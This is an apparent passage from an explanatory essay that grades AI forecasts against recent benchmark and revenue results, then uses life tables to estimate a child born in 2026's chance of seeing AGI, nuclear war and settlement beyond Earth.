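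Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that two mathematicians who had worked on the problem for about a year allege that OpenAI found out about their work and raced to publish first. If they are right, the AI may have had more human help than the survey's respondents imagined. The forecast would still be wrong, because by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Some forecasters did better. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in LEAP's 2025 survey gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. An answer of 81% now has a Brier score of 0.04 and an answer of 30% has a score of 0.49, where lower is better. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, in a July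 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Todd's scores for experts, the public and company leaders

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had also underestimated it. He includes his own errors, such as his August 2025 forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most LEAP panelists expected, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a wider gap between AI's performance on problems with known answers and on ones that need a new idea.

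Forecasts of how much people would use AI were closer. Most panelists expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher record, with four misses among the five high-profile predictions it had settled by September. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This count is compatible with Todd's finding, because the site picks its predictions by hand and marks them "missed" whether the delay is six months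 or 20 years.

Todd's rule is hard to apply to longer forecasts because his 18 months of data can't show whether delays stay within a year or grow with the length of the forecast. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years away. If leaders' dates slip by up to a year however far off they are, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2030. If the wait can triple, as it did when six months became 18, AGI could arrive as late as 2035.

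### One-year forecasts and the pace of AI 2027

Forecasters who expected very fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
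|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
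| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks better than it was because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% at about the time of the survey, so anyone who knew this had much less progress to predict. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but forecasters who tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. Even people who expected HLMI within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

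In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of change in each measured quantity with the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automate coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the two steps would take 32 and 51 months, putting them in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would fall in August 2027 and at the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they gave a later range for the 65% pace, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

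The overall figure combines predictions of very different accuracy. OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, but a plain average over single predictions gives 75% for the same data, and the median is 84%. They were grading their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result, so a critic can redo the calculations.

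A grade of 65% or 75% is good for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But the grades cover only the lead-up to its boldest claims, that AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Those claims concern 2027 and can't be graded yet.

### When AI took longer than predicted

Earlier experts made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, told their funder to expect "a significant advance" in areas such as language, self-improvement and creativity from ten people working for two months. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes this as the start of a cycle of hype and disappointment. Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within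 a generation. If a generation is 30 years, his deadline passed in 1997. Even if AGI arrives in 2033, the median date on Metaculus in early 2026, it will have taken more than twice as long as he expected.

We can't judge from Minsky's prediction how wrong the typical researcher of 1967 was, because people remember confident failures and forget cautious guesses. It does show that a leading researcher can be decades too early. Unlike today's forecasters, Minsky also had no measured trend to work from.

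A forecast based on a measured trend can still get the date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of effective compute with five guesses at how much AGI would need, one of them based on the human brain. Her method, called Bio Anchors, put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the method's disputed assumptions were right but its date was about 20 years too late.

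A model like this can describe the mechanism correctly and still be wrong by decades, because its predicted date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If AGI needs 10 billion times as much effective compute as the best current model, reaching it would take 21 years at threefold annual growth and 10 years at tenfold. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the judgment that Bio Anchors was 20 years too late is based on newer forecasts, which may be too early.

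### What good benchmark forecasts show about superintelligence

Forecasters' accuracy on recent AI progress does not settle the dispute over dates. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Evidence separates two views only if they predict different things. In odds, the rule is

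$$\frac{P(\text{early}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{late}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{early})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{late})}$$

Suppose you think HLMI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If people who expected it early had given a result like the one on FrontierMath a 40% chance, and people who expected it late had given it 35%, the result should raise your confidence in an early date from 50% to only 53%.

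The two sides can agree about benchmark results but interpret them differently. This is the main disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects HLMI to take decades. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam grants that AI forecasters have often been strikingly accurate, but thinks that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

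Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the people who said AI would improve very fast were clearly right, but that the job losses and rapid growth that should follow have not yet appeared. This counts against anyone who predicted them for 2026, but it is weaker evidence against the forecasters in Todd's review, most of whom expected ordinary life to continue for now.

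In the tournament, too, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasts of long-range catastrophic risks. Cotra's record also shows that short-range and long-range forecasting can be separate skills. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, but five years earlier had published a date for AGI that now looks far too late. Cotra had already moved that date to 2040 by 2022.

A better test would measure something the two sides disagree about, such as how much AI speeds up its own development. On this measure, *AI 2027* was behind schedule at the end of 2025, when its creators thought AI was helping research about as much as they had assumed it would at the start of the scenario. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests faster progress. Although its range is wide, that estimate is better evidence about the date of superintelligence than another high score in mathematics.

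### Whether shrinking timelines are evidence

The date AI Impacts' surveys give for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in every round since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. This trend alone does not show that researchers keep reacting too slowly or that the true date must be earlier still.

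A good forecaster's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040. They think there is a 60% chance that next year's news will be encouraging and raise their figure to 60%, and a 40% chance that it will be disappointing and lower it to 35%. The average is

$$0.6\times 60\%+0.4\times 35\%=50\%$$

If this forecaster expected a higher average, they should already have raised their forecast. But they will still revise upwards more often than downwards, because downward revisions, though less likely, would be larger. Even without any bias, three upward revisions in a row would happen about 22% of the time. AI Impacts' date has moved only three times, and by one year the first time, so the direction of these moves alone is weak evidence of slow reactions.

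Other forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. Müller and Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 polls found a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That was earlier than the 2061 AI Impacts found in 2016, although Müller and Bostrom's definition was easier to meet. During 2025, Metaculus users moved their forecast for general AI more than three years later. Daniel Kokotajlo also pushed his dates back in 2025, but in November 2026 he declared that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", Mother Jones reports.

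Extrapolating the changes in forecasts gives absurdly different answers, much like extrapolating the delays in Musk's plans for Mars. If the forecast wait keeps shrinking at its 2016 to 2024 rate, it reaches zero in 2030; at its 2016 to 2022 rate, it does so in the mid-2050s. If it changes as Metaculus' forecast did during 2025, the wait keeps growing and AGI never comes.

The scored forecasts are much better evidence that forecasters react slowly, because they have been checked against events. Superforecasters, researchers and LEAP's panelists all underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics, so there is good reason to expect the next benchmark results sooner than most people predict. These errors justify a smaller change to the dates forecast for superintelligence, which also depend on how well AI does messy work and whether its help with research keeps growing.

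If AI Impacts' next survey gives a date before 2042, someone who has already revised their forecast in response to the advances of 2025 and 2026 has no reason to revise it again, because the survey would reflect the same advances.

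## Turning forecasts into the chance that a child will see the event

Forecasters give dates for the world, not for one person. To find a child's chance of seeing an event, we also need the chance that the child is alive in each future year. For every year, we multiply the chance that the event first happens then by the chance that the child is still alive, and add up the results:

$$P=\sum_t f(t)\,S(t)$$

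Here $f(t)$ is the probability that the event first happens in year $t$, and $S(t)$ is the probability that the child is alive then. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening in 2040, a 30% chance of happening in 2100, and a 20% chance of never happening. About 99% of American children born in 2026 should be alive in 2040 and about 82% in 2100. Such a child's chance of seeing the event is $0.5\times 99\%+0.3\times 82\%$, or about 74%, compared with an 80% chance that the event happens at all.

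Epidemiologists use the same sum to calculate a person's lifetime risk of a disease. Ebeling, Modig and colleagues applied it to Swedish men aged 60 in *The effects of increasing longevity and changing incidence on lifetime risk differentials* (2018). Between 1994 and 2014, men became less likely to break a hip at any given age, but their remaining lifetime risk of a hip fracture rose because more of them lived to the ages when such fractures are common. Longer lives had little effect on the risk of colorectal cancer, which tends to occur earlier. Similarly, a child's life expectancy matters most for events that forecasters expect late in the century.

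### How long a child born in 2026 should live

Official life expectancy for a single year is usually a period figure. It assumes that today's newborn will face, at 70, the death rate of people who are 70 today. A cohort life table instead uses the death rates projected for the years in which people born in a given year reach each age. Since death rates have mostly been falling, this gives a higher life expectancy. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, the gap for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000 is around 8 to 10 years.

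The two measures also react differently to a disaster. *How period life expectancy can distort our interpretation of mortality crises* (2025) compares Covid's effect on both. In Mexico, period life expectancy fell by as much as 70 months, while cohort life expectancy fell by about four months. The period figure fell further because it is calculated as if every year of a person's life would be a pandemic year.

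*Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) gives both figures for a child born in the United States in 2026. The British figures come from ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), and the world figure comes from StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses United Nations data.

| | Period life expectancy | Cohort life expectancy |
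|---|---|---|
| American child born in 2026 | 78.9 | 84.3 |
| British girl born in 2024 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| British boy born in 2024 | 79.4 | 86.9 |
| World average, 2026 | 73.8 | |

The average child born in 2026 should live longer than the global period life expectancy of 73.8 years, because the United Nations expects that figure to reach 77.4 by 2054, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

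All the cohort figures depend on guesses about future medicine and health. ONS assumes that death rates at most ages will eventually fall by 1.1% a year. A British girl born in 2024 would live to 87.1 on average if they fell by 0.5% a year, and to 94.0 if they fell by 1.9%. The Health Foundation, a British charity, points out that improvements have slowed greatly or stalled since 2010. The projections are also based on trends from a period without superintelligence or nuclear war between major powers.

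The formula needs the share of children alive at each age as well as the average length of life. For the American child, this simple curve gives an average very close to the official one:

$$S(a)=0.99\,e^{-e^{(a-91)/10}}$$

Here $a$ is the child's age. The 0.99 allows for deaths early in life, and the rest of the formula makes the death rate rise by about 10% with each year of age. On this curve, 95% of people are still alive at 60. That agrees with the Health Foundation's projection that 96% of women and 94% of men born in England and Wales in 2005 will reach that age.

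Suppose that in a poorer country 5% of children die very young and the average life lasts 68 years. A similar curve fits these invented numbers, with 0.95 in place of 0.99 and 77 in place of 91.

| Year | 2042 | 2050 | 2065 | 2086 | 2098 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 16 | 24 | 39 | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| American child still alive | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| Child in the poorer country still alive | 95% | 95% | 93% | 79% | 52% | 45% |

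### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

The median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the quartiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Each of the four periods these dates create therefore has a 20% chance of containing AGI's arrival. If the chance is the same in every year within a period, the sum for the American child is:

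| AGI arrives | Child's age | Probability | Average share alive | Chance that the child sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | Up to 13 | 20% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 14 to 24 | 20% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 25 to 39 | 20% | 99% | 19.7% |
| 2066 to 2100 | 40 to 74 | 20% | 94% | 18.8% |
| Total | | 80% | | 78% |

Mortality lowers the chance by only two percentage points, because most of the probability falls before the child turns 40. The child in the poorer country has a 72% chance. Stopping the sum at 2100 matters more for the American child, who will probably live past 74. If the probability of AGI kept rising after 2100 as fast as it does from 2066 to 2100, the total would be about 85%.

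The 78% also depends on treating the panel's medians as if they were one person's forecast. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving by 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 30%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' own chances for 2050 are 30%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 30%. This affects the dates much more than the child's chance of seeing AGI in their lifetime. Even if AGI could arrive only in the 2090s, an 80% chance of it arriving by 2100 would still give the American child about a 70% chance of seeing it.

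The wording of AI Impacts' questions affects a child's chance of seeing the event far more than mortality does. In its 2024 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2098. If each were certain to arrive in that year, 99% of American children born in 2026 would live to see HLMI, at 16, and 85% would live to see FAOL, at 72. In the poorer country, only 52% would live to see FAOL.

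But the dates are uncertain, so we need the whole probability curves. Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 survey gives enough points on each curve for a rough estimate, if we assume the probability rises evenly between them. The American child then has a little over a 75% chance of seeing HLMI and a little under a 50% chance of seeing FAOL.

Suppose superintelligence has a probability $p$ of arriving within 30 years of AGI, and is equally likely to arrive in any of those years. Combining this with LEAP's AGI dates gives the American child about a $0.74p$ chance of seeing it. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 60% for vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI, which makes the child's chance 44%. In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, the median depended heavily on who was asked. It was 90% among people who attended AGI conferences and 50% among the most cited AI authors, which would make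 the child's chance 67% or 37% respectively.

These figures combine answers about differently defined machines, and they leave out any superintelligence that takes more than 30 years to follow AGI. They are still a reasonable summary of what broad surveys imply. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development soon would give a much higher number. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on superintelligence arriving after 2195, so his figure for the child could be close to 90%.

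### Nuclear war

For a constant yearly risk, using a fixed period of 80 years gives nearly the same result as the full sum. Williams and colleagues asked only about the years to 2045, so the first two rows below extend their participants' medians at the same yearly rate. The third row does the same with the nuclear experts' median from 1997.

| Forecast | Event | Over 80 years | American child | Child in the poorer country |
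|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 18% | 19% | 15% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 42% | 44% | 36% |
| Laplace's rule after 81 quiet years | Any wartime use | 49% | 50% | 44% |
| Hellman's 1% a year | Full-scale war | 55% | 57% | 48% |

Proportionally, a shorter life lowers a child's chance of seeing nuclear war more than the chance of seeing AGI. AGI is forecast early enough that most of its probability falls in childhood and early adulthood, while a constant risk of war continues for as long as the child lives.

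The experts and superforecasters of 2024 answered the same question, so the gap between 18% and 4% comes entirely from differences in judgement. Experts also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of their answers, extended in the same way, runs from 4% to 54%.

The difference between 18% for a catastrophe and 42% for any use in combat is probably mostly because the events differ, since a single weapon used on a battlefield would count as use in combat but not as a catastrophe. Some of the difference may come from asking different people 27 years apart. The 42% and 49% estimates are for nearly the same event, so they differ mainly because of method. Laplace's reasoning would give 31% instead of 49% if it started from the less pessimistic assumption of 1% a year.

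Hellman's 55% is the highest figure in the table, although it is for full-scale war, the rarest of these events. That definition should make his figure lower than the experts' 18%, so his is higher only because he judges the risk to be greater than they do. His own range of 0.3% to 3% a year gives a chance of 21% to 91% over 80 years.

### Settlement beyond Earth

Metaculus has forecasts for several space milestones that can go into the same formula.

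| Event | Metaculus forecast | American child's chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| First people land on Mars | 75% by May 2057 | At least 74% |
| First baby born away from Earth | 50% by October 2057, 89% by 2120 | About 82% |
| Sustainable presence beyond Earth | 40% by 2100 | 35% to 38% by 2100 |

The Mars figure is a minimum because it leaves out the quarter of the probability that falls after May 2057, when the child will still be 30 or 31. If half of that quarter fell before 2100, the total would be about 86%. The figure for the first baby assumes that the probability rises evenly from 2057 to 2120.

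The child would have a 35% chance of seeing a sustainable presence beyond Earth if it could arrive only in the 2090s, and a 38% chance if it could arrive at any time from 2050. Both numbers are probably too high for a fully self-sustaining settlement.

The formula also covers only the first time something happens. To estimate the chance that people will be living off Earth when the child is old, a forecaster would need the chance that a settlement stays open as well.

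### Changing risks and longer lives

All the nuclear totals assume that the yearly risk stays the same for 80 years. Forecasts that cover several dates give this some support. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts gave a 1% chance by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100 that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. According to Williams and colleagues, these all come to 0.11% or 0.12% a year. But this shows only that the experts didn't expect a trend, and they could be wrong. If the 2024 experts' yearly rate halved after 2045, the 80-year total would fall from 18% to about 12%. If it doubled, the total would rise to about 28%.

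Longer lives, which superintelligence could help bring about, would add little to a child's chance of seeing AGI by 2100. They would add much more to the chance of seeing a nuclear war, because the child would be exposed to the risk for longer. At the 2024 experts' rate, someone who lived for 150 years would have a 31% chance of seeing a nuclear catastrophe. At Hellman's rate, they would have a 78% chance of seeing a full-scale war.

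### Seeing an event and surviving it

The formula counts a child as seeing a war if they are alive when it begins, even if it kills them the same day, so the chance of seeing a catastrophe is higher than the chance of dying in one. A nuclear catastrophe at Williams and colleagues' threshold could kill 10 million people, about one in 830 of the 8.3 billion alive in 2026. Most children would survive it, though a child in a targeted city might not. The tournament's threshold was the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so its experts' 8% forecast implies at least a 0.8% chance that a randomly chosen person would die in such a war by 2100.

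The 78% for AGI also includes futures in which AI kills the child. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. To estimate the chance that the child will live for decades with advanced AI, one has to subtract the cases in which the child dies soon after it arrives.

Deaths in one event also reduce the chance of seeing the next. Ebeling and colleagues' method treats the death rate and the rate of new disease as independent, and the simple lifetime formula makes the same assumption. That assumption fails if a war in 2045 kills a child who would otherwise have seen AGI in 2060. A war that killed 10 million people would barely change the number of children who live to see AGI, but one that killed half of humanity would change it a lot.

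### How the three events affect one another

A war could also delay AI by destroying chip factories, power stations and research centres. The 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 in AI Impacts' survey is conditional on no such disruption, so the possibility of war lowers it. At 1% a year, the chance of a full-scale war in the 16 years after 2026 is about 15%. Even if every such war prevented HLMI by 2042, the 50% would fall only to about 43%. The fall would be smaller than that because a war might start after HLMI had arrived.

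AI could make a settlement far easier to build. It could also raise the risk of nuclear war or lower it, for instance by giving leaders better warning systems. Because AI could affect both of the other events, multiplying the three separate probabilities won't give the chance that a child sees all three.

Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with fast AI progress and one with slow. The probabilities below are invented, and the events are independent within each future.

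| Chance that the child sees | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A nuclear catastrophe | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| A settlement beyond Earth | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| All three | 16.2% | 0.1% | 8% |
| None of them | 2.8% | 72.9% | 38% |

Multiplying the three averages gives a 3.5% chance of seeing all three events and a 26% chance of seeing none. Both figures are too low, because all three events are more likely in the fast future than in the slow one. The chance of seeing at least one is 62%, not the 74% that multiplication gives.

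The result depends on whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. If we swap the two nuclear figures, making the chance of a catastrophe 10% with fast AI and 30% with slow AI, the three averages stay the same. But the chance that the child sees all three events falls from 8% to about 3%, and the chance of seeing none falls from 38% to 30%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of each event and still differ almost threefold on the chance that a child will see them all.
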